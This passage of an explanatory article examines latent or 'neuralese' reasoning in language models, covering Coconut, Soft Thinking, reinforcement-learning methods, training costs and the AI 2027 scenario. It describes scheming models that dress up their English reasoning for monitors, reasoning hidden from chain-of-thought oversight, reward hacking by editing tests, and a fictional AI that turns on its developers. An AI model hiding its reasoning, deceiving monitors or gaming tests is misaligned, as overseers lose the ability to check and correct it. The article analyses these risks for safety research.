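Biddulph conceded that Coconut was far from the worst possible case. The Meta team regretted that the model needed written solutions to learn from, because they ideally wanted it to discover the best continuous thoughts by itself from just questions and answers. Biddulph was glad it needed the solutions, because he thought a model trained on human reasoning might be less likely to develop a completely alien way of thinking.

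This is only partly reassuring, because Coconut's training doesn't require the vectors to represent the deleted steps. A model could therefore learn from human solutions and still use its vectors in ways no person would recognise.

He also pointed out that people can make the model switch back to English partway through. The Meta team could mix problems from earlier stages into later training, so the model kept its ability to write out a solution from any step. The team relied on this ability when it interrupted the model to look for signs of a search.

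Biddulph gave two reasons not to rely on this. The model might reason quite differently in vectors than in English, so the sentence it writes after an interruption would be poor evidence of its earlier thoughts. And a model that was scheming, meaning it was secretly pursuing goals its developers did not want, could probably tell which mode it was in, and could then make its English look better for human readers.

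The first problem is that a model's words can give a misleading picture of the vectors it reasons with, even when the model isn't scheming. When Coconut was interrupted on ProsQA, its words suggested that it was still searching, but later work on its hidden states suggested that it had the answer from the start.

### Neuralese in *AI 2027*

The idea reached many more people on 3 April 2025, when Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses thousands of AI agents to speed up its research. In March 2027, the agents help it make a breakthrough called "neuralese recurrence and memory". Recurrence means feeding a network's internal state back into it, as Coconut does, but the version in the story is more powerful. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cited the Meta paper as an early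 implementation and expected vectors to carry far more information than tokens.

OpenBrain uses the breakthrough to build a model called Agent-3. Until then, its staff could find out what a model was thinking by reading its chain of thought. Now they have to ask the model to summarise its thoughts, or study the vectors with tools that reveal only a little. Later in 2027 they suspect that the next model, Agent-4, is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company goes back to models that reason in English, which lets it build safer successors.

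The date was a guess about when the method would become worth using. As far as the authors knew, no leading laboratory was using it in its best models in April 2025, and they thought inefficient training was the likely reason. They expected this to change by about spring 2027. Some critics accused them of misleading readers by giving such an important role to a hypothetical technology.

But the plot doesn't depend entirely on vectors. The authors acknowledged that models might instead learn an efficient artificial language that people can't follow, or that companies might train written reasoning to look good until it no longer revealed anything. They also accepted that the first AI systems to automate AI research could still think in mostly faithful English. In that case, they wrote, people would notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic. The loss of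 readable reasoning was therefore an assumption, and it affected how the rest of the scenario turned out.

### Doubts about the technology

Several people who discussed Biddulph's post thought the technology was further off than he feared. Around April 2025, Cole Wyeth commented that neuralese was probably just hard to get working. He argued that it was an obvious idea, yet nobody seemed to have got convincing results from it. He counted the Meta paper as a negative result and said this was unsurprising because transformer training amounts to rejecting recurrence.

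History supports his last point. Before transformers, most neural networks for language were recurrent, carrying a vector forward from each word to the next. Transformers removed that loop, which made it practical to train them on far more data, and Coconut brings it back.

Wyeth also relied on a comment from the user wassname, who had looked for a replication of Coconut and found none. Wyeth took this to mean that the results had failed to replicate, which wassname had not claimed. Other researchers later reproduced the GPT-2 scores closely, which showed that the scores were real. Wyeth's broader complaint held up better, because the scores turned out to be poor evidence that the model was using the vectors to reason.

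Another commenter, rotatingpaguro, worked with people who had started on similar methods before Meta. In January, rotatingpaguro thought safety researchers should give up as soon as possible on the hope that laboratories would keep using human language once it became inconvenient, because researchers who cared about the risk were not coordinated enough to hold back from one particular technique. By April, rotatingpaguro thought neuralese looked less feasible and that people who were uncertain should at least not develop it themselves.

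Not everyone agreed that vector reasoning would be bad for safety. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, written after CODI had improved on Coconut, suggested that in extremely large and powerful systems, vector reasoning might be safer and easier to interpret than reasoning in text. The post also said that no large model of this kind existed, and that the best public ones were about the size of GPT-2 and specialised in narrow tasks. Researchers therefore had no suitable system for testing whether vector reasoning would make powerful models safer or more dangerous.

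Most of these arguments assumed that vectors would replace text, as they do in a fully trained Coconut model. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) reviewed the new methods on 31 March, and a commenter called nostalgebraist asked whether latent and written reasoning are more like substitutes or complements when a model uses both. If they are substitutes, a laboratory that gets good results from vectors has little reason to keep using long written chains. If they are complements, the model does best with both, so some of its reasoning stays in text even after the laboratory adopts vectors. A monitor would then still have text to check, but each written step might follow from a longer stretch of latent reasoning that the monitor could not read.

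## What a model could gain by reasoning in vectors

Vectors could replace written reasoning or only supplement it, depending on how much better models perform with them. The best-known argument for vectors is that a vector can hold far more information than a token.

### Room for more information

The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its choice of one token conveys at most

$$\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

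A continuous thought in the same model is a vector of 768 numbers. If the computer stores each number in 16 bits, the vector has room for

$$768 \times 16 = 12{,}288 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 790 times as much. *AI 2027* makes the same calculation for a larger model, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (16.6 bits each) and vectors of several thousand numbers, and estimates that vectors could transmit over 1,000 times more information than tokens. It compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on a few minutes later.

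A single vector can hold the contents of many tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers adjusted one input vector until a language model could reproduce a whole text from it, and the longest text was 1,568 tokens. With Llama 3.2-1B, they fitted 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors, or 448 tokens each. That is less than a quarter of the theoretical capacity of a vector of that length, which is 1,931 tokens.

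But a model that can recover a text from a vector can't necessarily reason with that vector. The researchers found these vectors by searching from outside the model, while a reasoning model has to produce each thought in one forward pass and use it in the next. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) points out that if such a vector captured a text's meaning, a model given the vector should keep its abilities on other tasks, but the model lost some of them. Coconut's results on grade-school maths also suggest that models leave most of a vector's capacity unused. The version that reasoned in text used 25 tokens per problem, which carry at most 390 bits, while Coconut's six thoughts could hold 73,728 bits. The text version was still almost nine points more accurate.

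The comparison also leaves out the vectors that later positions can already read through attention. A 12-layer model has 11 of them per position, with room for about 135,000 bits in total, so it retains much more than the person in the analogy. *AI 2027* acknowledges that attention passes these vectors along. Only the channel from late layers back to early ones is narrow, and a model can send more through it by writing more tokens. If a late result takes 100 bits to express, seven tokens are enough. Within a single model, more bandwidth mostly means fewer tokens, unless tokens express the result badly.

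It is also unclear how much of the information a token leaves out is worth keeping. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post that collects arguments on both sides, suggests that this detail may be superfluous, and that early layers may work better without everything left over from the previous position. Discrete symbols also make errors easier to correct. Once a model has written "95", the next step starts from exactly 95, whereas a vector that is slightly off can drift further with each pass. In favor of vectors, the post cites the technologist Eric Drexler's idea that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use vectors consisted of symbols for the sounds of human speech.

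### Fewer tokens

Models that reason in text use many tokens to make their sentences fluent. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that took 157 tokens to multiply 43 by 34, starting with a sentence about how it could simplify the problem by breaking the numbers into more manageable parts. The paper's method reduced the total to 96 tokens.

Soft Thinking is a compromise between Coconut and ordinary text. The model computes a probability $p_k$ for every token $k$, as usual. But instead of choosing one, it averages their embeddings, weighted by probability, and takes the result as its next input:

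$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e(k)$$

Suppose the model could multiply by 4 or by 30 first, and gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4. The next input is $0.6\,e(4) + 0.4\,e(30)$. In practice the team kept only the 10 or 15 most likely tokens. The model writes its final answer in the normal way.

The method needs no training because the mixtures, unlike raw hidden states, stay close to the inputs the model was trained on. When the team fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, without Coconut's training, the model solved no problems and ran to the length limit every time.

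The team tested three large models on maths and science questions and on programming tasks. Each accuracy figure is an average over several tests, and the savings are calculated only from correct solutions.

| Model | Tests | Written reasoning | Soft Thinking | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Maths and science | 83.8% | 86.3% | 11.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Programming | 85.7% | 86.2% | 16.1% |
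| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Maths and science | 81.3% | 83.0% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Programming | 83.2% | 84.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Maths and science | 81.3% | 82.4% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Programming | 83.1% | 83.8% | 16.3% |

The largest of these models has more than 500 times as many parameters as Coconut's GPT-2, and it gained about a point. Even that may overstate the benefit of the mixtures, because Soft Thinking also ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a set number of steps in a row. Without this rule, the unfamiliar inputs could make the model repeat itself until it ran out of space. On the 2024 AIME, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with the rule and 73.3% without it, compared with 76.9% for ordinary written reasoning without the rule, so the stopping rule accounts for more than the whole gain on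 that test. The team also reported the best result from up to 16 combinations of settings. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about two problems.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the basic method on three 32-billion-parameter models, two of which were also in the original experiments. They used the original team's software without its stopping rule, so the model stopped thinking only when its end-of-thinking marker became the most likely token. Average accuracy over eight tests was 2.3 to 6.4 points lower than with ordinary written reasoning. The lack of the stopping rule probably explains part of the disagreement with the original results.

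They then added randomness to the mixture. If $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ and $g_i$ is a random number drawn afresh for each token, the new weight of that token is:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\right)}$$

The lower $\tau$ is, the closer the result is to a single token rather than a mixture. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the method's published average scores were 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than those for written reasoning. The individual scores for two of the models imply slightly larger gains, up to 1.6 points.

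The savings in tokens look more solid, but it is less clear that they require vectors. Taking the most likely token at each step of the 96-token solution to 43 × 34 produces a tidy English explanation that a model could simply have written. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the redundancy of written reasoning as a central reason for moving away from it, but redundancy is just as good a reason to write less. There is plenty to cut, since QwQ-32B used an average of 1,556 tokens on GSM8K, while the written-reasoning model that Coconut was compared with used about 25. Soft Thinking reduced QwQ's average only to 1,391.

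Shorter text can be less accurate, though. Zhang and colleagues also had the models write ordinary text while always choosing the most likely token. On maths and science, QwQ-32B used 7.8% fewer tokens this way and its accuracy rose by 0.8 points. On programming, all three models used fewer tokens than with Soft Thinking, but their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 10.5 points. So mixtures may preserve something that crude shortening loses. A fairer test would compare them with a model trained to write briefly.

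Newer methods train models to use such inputs. According to *Latent-GRPO* (2026), a method called Latent-SFT has outperformed ordinary training on written solutions while using shorter reasoning chains. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to mixtures of tokens and claims better results than the same kind of training on ordinary text, but says reasoning can still degrade when the mixtures are unfamiliar to the model. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning has not substantially improved looped models, which reason by running the same layers repeatedly.

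### Several paths at once

Shibo Hao, who led the work on Coconut, told Quanta Magazine that a model reasoning in vectors can keep its uncertainties until it is ready to answer (*To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*). *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) then proved that this can help with one kind of problem.

The problem is graph reachability. The model gets a network of one-way connections, a starting node and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination can be reached from the starting node. ProsQA, the benchmark on which Coconut does best, is the same problem in words.

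Suppose that A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The transformer in the proof starts with the embedding of A. Its first thought is an equal mixture of A, B and C, and its second is an equal mixture of all five nodes. In general, if $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$, then thought $c$ is:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

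Two layers are enough to get from one thought to the next. In the prompt, a marker token follows each connection, and the first layer copies the connection's two ends onto that marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every connection that starts from a node in the mixture and adds the node at the other end. The layer's MLP then removes faint traces of other nodes and evens out the weights. To answer, the model picks whichever destination is more strongly present in the mixture.

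This takes about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps separating any two connected nodes. The best known method for a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes out its steps needs on the order of $n^2$ tokens for $n$ nodes. Graphs in ProsQA average 23 nodes, for which $n^2$ is 529, while the routes average about four steps. The theorem shows that vectors are efficient here, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many tokens. Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work.

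The proof also assumes that each node has its own token and that the embeddings of all tokens are at right angles to one another, so that the model can separate a mixture of them cleanly. A vector of 768 numbers allows only 768 such directions. The construction needs one direction per token in each of three blocks, so GPT-2's vocabulary would require vectors of more than 150,000 numbers. Zhu and colleagues note that real models could pack information more tightly by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

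They also trained a small model to see whether it would find this solution. It had two layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a separate token for every node. With continuous thoughts, it solved nearly all of a set of ProsQA questions that take three or four steps. With written reasoning, the same model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. At the first step, the model gave about 50 times as much attention to connections it could reach as to those it couldn't. By the fourth step the ratio was only about two to one, and most of the attention went to connections on the correct route. The mixture therefore seems to narrow over the steps, which is useful for solving problems but differs from the even spread in the proof.

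Reachability suits this kind of search unusually well. The model has to track only which nodes it has reached, not how it got there, and it can expand all the reached nodes with the same operation. Many other problems also require tracking which facts belong together. If one attempt at an algebra problem has $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, while another has $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, the sum of the vectors for all four facts doesn't record which $x$ goes with which $y$. A model could learn a richer encoding that does, but the theorem doesn't show how. The team leaves the advantages of vectors in more general settings as an open question.

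Zhang and colleagues offer a more general argument for mixtures of tokens. To find the true probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, one would have to follow every possible next token $t$ and average the results. Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and runs the model once:

$$\sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \;\approx\; p\Big(y \,\Big|\, x, \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, t\Big)$$

The two sides agree only if the model responds to a mixture of tokens with a matching mixture of its responses to each one. Wu and colleagues checked this on nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. They ran the model on the mixture and on each of its two most likely tokens alone. The predictions from the mixture were almost identical to those from the most likely token and often shared almost nothing with those from the second. In another experiment, they gave two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and followed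 both through the layers. Traces of both grew over the first two or three layers, then the second faded and the first dominated. Feeding back the mixture therefore had nearly the same effect as always picking the most likely token, which explains why adding randomness helped.

These models were not trained to hold several paths. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) examined models that were, using Latent-SFT on grade-school maths. It compared each latent step with several valid written solutions to the same problem and found that the evidence in a step was spread over three or four of them on average. This is the best sign so far that the effect extends beyond graphs. But different solutions to a simple problem often share the same calculations, so a single line of reasoning could appear to support several. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who saw superposition only in models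 trained from scratch, found that success in those models depended on the length of the vectors, not the number of layers, which fits the proof's requirement for sufficiently long vectors.

### Thoughts that words express badly

The case for vectors would be much stronger if some useful thoughts could not be written down at a reasonable length. Besides the example of the mathematician mentally rotating a shape, Biddulph gave his readers a sentence full of misspellings and asked whether they could explain exactly how their brains corrected it. He thought that describing every useful rule of thumb in a model's vectors might take thousands of tokens, even for a small logic puzzle.

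Some people seem to think without words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes Albert Einstein, who said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking and that he thought in signs and more or less clear images. The post also cites a study that found no link between damaged inner speech and executive function or attention, but the study had only 11 patients and tested their inner speech by having them rhyme silently. Even people who think in images write things down when a problem gets long.

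Biddulph based his comparison between English and hand-coded knowledge on the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat systems designed around what people know. By that reasoning, models should do better once they can choose their own way of thinking.

The analogy is imperfect because a language model learns to reason in English from an enormous amount of text, by a general method that has scaled very well, rather than being programmed by hand. No comparable collection of wordless thoughts exists to learn from. Luke Zettlemoyer, a language researcher at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that models can learn any kind of reasoning that exists in texts, and that a continuous space could also open up many possibilities that don't help.

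Current methods are also a poor test of Biddulph's idea. According to *SLPO* (2026), they mostly train models to compress written reasoning, which does little to encourage thoughts that nobody could write down. Reinforcement learning could encourage them, since it rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tried this with chess, where thinking in pictures ought to be useful. It trained a model in stages to use latent thoughts, then applied reinforcement learning. When it interfered with the thoughts to test whether their content mattered, it found no evidence that the model relied on that content, either before or after the reinforcement learning.

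Robots may offer a better test because their tasks inherently involve shapes and movements. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) trains a robot-control model whose latent thoughts have to match both the camera images and the robot's actions. This model also starts with written reasoning and gradually moves it into vectors, but the images and actions give the vectors something to represent besides text.

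### Messages between agents

The bandwidth argument is more convincing for groups of agents than for a single model. Within one model, attention already carries vectors from position to position, but two agents that communicate in text can exchange only tokens. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's agents avoid this limit by using memory banks made of vectors. Agents working for the same person or company, or on the same type of job, can share some of these banks.

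The experimental support is old and small. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes a game from the 2017 work on translating neuralese, in which two agents see the same pair of bird pictures and the one that knows which bird has a star must tell the other by sending a vector. Such agents learn their code together, for a single task. Copies of one large model might exchange vectors more easily because they all process them the same way, but a model from another company would need special training to read them. Text works between any two models, and people and ordinary software can use the same message. A company would have to weigh that convenience against any gain in speed, and the small games with birds and cars don't show how large that gain would be for agents doing long projects.

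## What it costs to train a model that reasons in vectors

Reasoning in vectors makes a model harder to train, so any gain has to justify that difficulty. In use, a continuous thought takes about as long as a token, and both kinds of model must finish one step before starting the next. During training, an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens in a sequence at once, but a model that feeds its hidden states back still has to work step by step. This largely explains why laboratories did not switch to latent reasoning as soon as Coconut appeared.

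### A thousand positions at once

Suppose GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, is training on a text of 1,001 tokens. It has 1,000 predictions to make, one for each token after the first. The text is already written, so all 1,000 inputs are available from the start, and the first layer processes them together. A mask stops each position from reading later ones, so the model can't copy the answer. The second layer needs only the first layer's outputs at the same and earlier positions, so it can also process every position together. After 48 such steps the model has made all 1,000 predictions, and training compares each one with the token that actually came next.

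Now suppose that the final hidden state at each position becomes the input at the next, as with Coconut's thoughts. Position 2 can't enter the first layer until position 1 has left the last one, and position 3 has to wait for position 2. With $L$ layers and $T$ positions, the number of steps that have to run one after another rises from $L$ to $L \times T$:

$$48 \;\longrightarrow\; 48 \times 1{,}000 = 48{,}000$$

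The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but the chips that train language models are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. When only one position is ready to process, most of the chip is idle, and it has to fetch each layer's weights from memory to do a thousandth of the usual work.

A developer can keep the chip busy by processing the first position of many texts together, then the second position of all of them, and so on. But each update to the model still takes 48,000 steps in a row. Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) explains that laboratories rarely let a training run last more than six months, so slower updates mean fewer of them. Putting more text into each update makes up for this only up to a point, after which returns diminish sharply.

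Training also has to send corrections back through the same chain. Researchers have known since the 1990s that corrections become erratic over long chains. One remedy is to send them back through only the last few steps, but then the early steps get little guidance. In March 2025, Arike reviewed a looped model trained this way and doubted that such corrections could teach a model to make complex plans in its hidden states.

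The Meta team avoided most of this extra computation by starting from a trained transformer and adding only six thoughts. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes that limit to the computing needed to send corrections back through every thought. By comparison, a model such as QwQ-32B writes over a thousand tokens on the same kind of problem. Looped models repeat layers at each position but can still process all positions together, which may be part of the appeal of the technique that OpenAI reportedly uses in Astra.

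### No vectors to imitate

A model that learns from text gets a correct next token at every position, over an enormous amount of writing. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a continuous thought gives the model no correct answer to imitate in training and no set of probabilities to sample from.

Even assembling a collection of correct vectors would be hard. A hidden state has meaning only within the model that produced it, and that meaning shifts whenever training changes the model's weights. English keeps its meaning throughout training and across models.

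Coconut and CODI therefore both start from written solutions. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "imitation-bound".

Shibo Hao told Quanta Magazine in April 2025 that he suspected Coconut would have done better at maths if it had been trained to reason in latent space from the start. Training would then be sequential, and therefore slower, throughout. Hao also expected latent reasoning to take time to become mainstream, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in existing designs and would have to re-engineer them.

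*13 Arguments* adds a point from James Chua, who thinks that natural language may be a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes make a model worse even if a better way of reasoning exists further away. People spell out their reasoning in words when they write, so training on their text favours models that do the same. A model that reasons in vectors also still has to produce emails, essays and code. If its concepts are far from human ones, it has to translate them, and if they are close, it gains less from reasoning without words.

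### What reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning might seem to solve the problem of missing data, because it needs only a way to check the final answer. A widely used version, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm compares it with the group's average $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

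If the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A$ is 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the others. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to $A$.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing. It therefore has to be able to solve some problems before reinforcement learning starts. A model that has learned from human text can usually solve some by reasoning in words. But QwQ-32B solved none when it had to reason in raw hidden states without special training, so there would have been no correct attempts to reward.

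The attempts also have to differ. Text varies because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but Coconut computes the same vectors every time for the same question. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) makes this criticism of Soft Thinking, whose mixtures of tokens are also the same every time. Even if the vectors did vary, GRPO would need the probability of each one in order to raise or lower it. A transformer gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary but not for its hidden states.

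### Rewarding vectors

Butt and colleagues solved the last two problems by adding noise. Their model computes the same kind of mixture as Soft Thinking, $h_t$. They then add random numbers with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so the next input is a slightly different vector, $\tilde{h}_t$. Because they chose the noise, they know how probable each result was:

$$\log \pi(\tilde{h}_t) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tilde{h}_t - h_t \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

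After a correct answer, training moves the model's own mixture towards the noisy vector it used. The method doesn't need written solutions, and it allowed chains of up to 512 vectors during training.

The team tested it on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and describes the results as roughly equal to ordinary reinforcement learning when a model gets one attempt. Results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were more mixed. Models trained on similarly hard problems scored four to five points lower with vectors than with ordinary tokens. Models trained on grade-school maths scored higher with vectors, largely because ordinary training had made them worse at the harder problems. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 44.4% to 20.2% after ordinary training, but scored 44.7% after training with vectors.

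Training with vectors had a clearer advantage when a model got 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. After training on competition maths, Llama 3.2-3B solved 82.2% of MATH-500 with vector training and 78.7% with ordinary training. But it had solved 82.0% before either kind of training, so training with vectors seems to have preserved the variety of its attempts without adding much to it.

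The models generally did best when they trained with vectors and then reasoned in ordinary tokens. A developer who adopted this method would have no reason to give up readable text. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) counts the work by Butt and colleagues among early attempts that did worse than ordinary tokens. It attributes the worse results to the lack of randomness in soft tokens, although Butt and colleagues had added noise for that reason.

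*SofT-GRPO* adds its noise to the weights of the tokens in the mixture, and claims to beat reasoning in ordinary tokens. *Latent-GRPO* tested that claim by training models that had already learned to reason in short chains of mixtures. SofT-GRPO raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on grade-school maths by 0.27 points and lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average on harder problems by 2.57 points. Standard GRPO did worse because training collapsed every time.

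The paper attributes part of the trouble to the noise. If a token's random number is negative, training can lower that token's weight even though the attempt succeeded, so Latent-GRPO uses only positive noise. Another difficulty is that a mixture of two good steps may not be a good step. One correct solution to 43 × 34 might begin with 43 × 4 and another with 43 × 30. A model that writes text commits to one of them. A vector can hold both, which is supposedly the great advantage of vectors, but a model that learns from both solutions can end up with a blended first vector that leads to neither. Latent-GRPO therefore reinforces the first step of only one correct attempt.

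With these changes, the 7-billion-parameter model did better than the same base model trained to reason in text. Its chains averaged 1,649 steps, against 5,466 for text. This is the most favourable result for vectors so far, but the text model it beat was not very strong. On the 2024 AIME, the text model solved 16.6% of the problems and the vector model 26.6%, whereas QwQ-32B, a larger model with far more training, solves about 77% in text. Latent-GRPO also needs supervised training before the rewards begin. The paper found that rewards alone could not reliably teach an ordinary model to reason in vectors. Butt and colleagues trained their models without this stage, perhaps because the models could keep reasoning much as they did in text.

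Neither method uses raw hidden states, as Coconut does. SLPO, a method from You and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to those states by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) so that each attempt produces different vectors. At every step it runs the model four times, fits a bell curve to the results and uses the curve to estimate how probable the actual vector was. It also lets the model decide when to stop, after at most 12 thoughts. Average accuracy on grade-school maths rose by 0.1 to 2.7 points across Coconut and CODI models. The models used more thoughts on harder problems, though the correlation was weak at 0.26. CODI on GPT-2 nearly doubled its thoughts, from 6 to an average of 11.7, but its average accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a point.

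Yang and colleagues built Switch, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes ordinary text but can enter latent mode for a few steps at a time. Special tokens mark where each latent stretch begins and ends. The team trained it first with a curriculum like Coconut's, then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On MATH-500, Switch scored 66.7% before reinforcement learning and 79.3% after it. The team got 46.6% from Coconut with the same base model.

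The table compares the main results with written reasoning. The results from Butt and colleagues are for Llama 3.2-3B after training on competition maths. Their model trained with vectors reasons in text during the test.

| Method | Parameters | Tests | Written reasoning | Trained with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butt and colleagues | 3 billion | MATH-500 | 49.1% | 44.5% |
| Latent-GRPO | 7 billion | Three maths tests, one science test | 37.45% | 41.72% |
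| SLPO with CODI | 1 billion | Three grade-school maths tests | 56.3% (no RL) | 55.0% |
| Switch | 8 billion | MATH-500 | 80.6% (no RL) | 79.3% |

"No RL" means that the researchers gave the written-reasoning model only supervised training, while the vector model also got reinforcement learning. This gave the vector model an advantage in those two comparisons. When neither model had received reinforcement learning, Switch scored 14 points lower than the written-reasoning model.

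It is also unclear how much Switch's hidden steps contribute. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems on which the model used them from 81% to 58%, even though the reward included a bonus for correct answers that used them. The team had to force the model to stay in latent mode for at least four steps because it would otherwise leave after one. In a training run that scored 72.6%, replacing the hidden vectors with random ones of the same length gave 72%, and leaving the hidden steps out gave 70%. Skipping the steps also turned 19% of a group of correct answers into wrong ones, which the team cites as evidence that the steps matter. But the group included only problems that the model had solved using latent mode, so any disturbance could only lower the score.

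### A larger model instead

In a comment on Arike's March 2025 review, nostalgebraist asked whether latent reasoning replaces written reasoning or adds to it, and whether it beats an ordinary transformer that uses the same amount of computing power. Recurrence lets a model do things it otherwise couldn't, but so does making the model bigger. nostalgebraist argued that a laboratory that can afford to turn its transformer into a Coconut could spend the same money on a larger transformer.

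None of the four experiments in the table makes this comparison. They hold the base model fixed and report the length of the reasoning, but not the compute needed to train the model to reason that way. Meta's results for Coconut allow a rough check. With answer-only training, Llama 3-8B scored 16 points higher on GSM8K than Llama 3.2-3B, while adding continuous thoughts to the smaller model raised its score by less than six points. Switching to the larger model therefore helped more than adding vector reasoning, but this doesn't settle the question, because the models differ in more than size and the larger one takes more compute to run.

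nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-4 could solve some problems in a single forward pass that GPT-3.5 could solve only by writing out steps. People then gave GPT-4 harder problems, on which it needed written steps again, so they didn't use less written reasoning. A model with more powerful latent reasoning might likewise write as much as before, adding to written reasoning rather than replacing it. A written chain can also keep growing as a problem produces more intermediate results, while a single hidden state has a fixed size. This limits looped models more than Coconut, which can look back at all its earlier thoughts.

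Switch offers some evidence that reasoning in vectors and reasoning in text complement each other. On MATH-500, it wrote an average of 1,721 tokens per problem, only 17% fewer than the model that reasoned entirely in text, so a monitor would still have most of the text to read. Coconut, on the same base model, wrote about 10 tokens per problem and was far less accurate.

Arike replied that developers should still care how much a model can do between written tokens. Among about equally capable designs, he would choose the one that allows the least unseen reasoning, because it gives the model less opportunity to form a hidden deceptive plan.

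### What readable reasoning is worth to a developer

A laboratory that switched would also lose a tool its engineers use every day. If a model ignores an instruction, its chain of thought may show whether it misread the instruction, forgot it or decided something else mattered more. *13 Arguments* gives further examples from existing products. Anthropic's classifiers for catching misuse monitor what a model writes, and OpenAI's method for teaching models to follow its safety rules relies on training them on written reasoning.

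Readable reasoning also helps developers detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. A model that has to fix a program might instead change the tests so that the broken program passes. It would get the same reward as for a real fix, but its chain of thought may contain the plan. A company has a commercial reason to catch this even if it doesn't care about safety, since a model that learns to cheat on tests is a worse programmer.

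Customers also benefit from seeing the reasoning. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quoted nostalgebraist, who had switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a task. It didn't seem smarter than the alternative, but its interface made it much easier to work out how to prompt it. This incentive has limits, since OpenAI chose to hide o1's raw reasoning. Arike puts more weight on the benefit to a laboratory's own researchers, who can read where a model goes wrong and design training to correct it. He considers this one of the better reasons to expect that laboratories won't switch to reasoning in vectors. Another commenter doubted that any laboratory would give up better performance for such conveniences.

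### When more of the training is sequential anyway

*13 Arguments* also replies to the argument about parallel training. An ordinary transformer saves a lot of time in pretraining, when it learns from existing text, by processing all positions together. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate its attempts one token at a time, so recurrence adds less delay. Laboratories once used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but judging by its 2025 announcement of Grok 4, xAI seems to have used equal amounts for each. As the share of reinforcement learning grows, recurrence should slow training less.

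Suppose that recurrence makes pretraining ten times as expensive and reinforcement learning no more expensive. If a developer previously spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on reinforcement learning, the whole run would cost 9.9 times as much as before. If the spending was equal, the run would cost 5.5 times as much, and if nine-tenths went to reinforcement learning, it would cost 1.9 times as much. The penalty shrinks as the share spent on reinforcement learning grows, but it remains large until reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget.

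A lab could avoid this penalty by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding recurrence afterwards, as the Meta team did. The ratio of spending would then matter much less, and the main obstacle would be getting a model that thinks in words to think in vectors. More computing power for reinforcement learning helps only if the model can already solve some problems in vectors.

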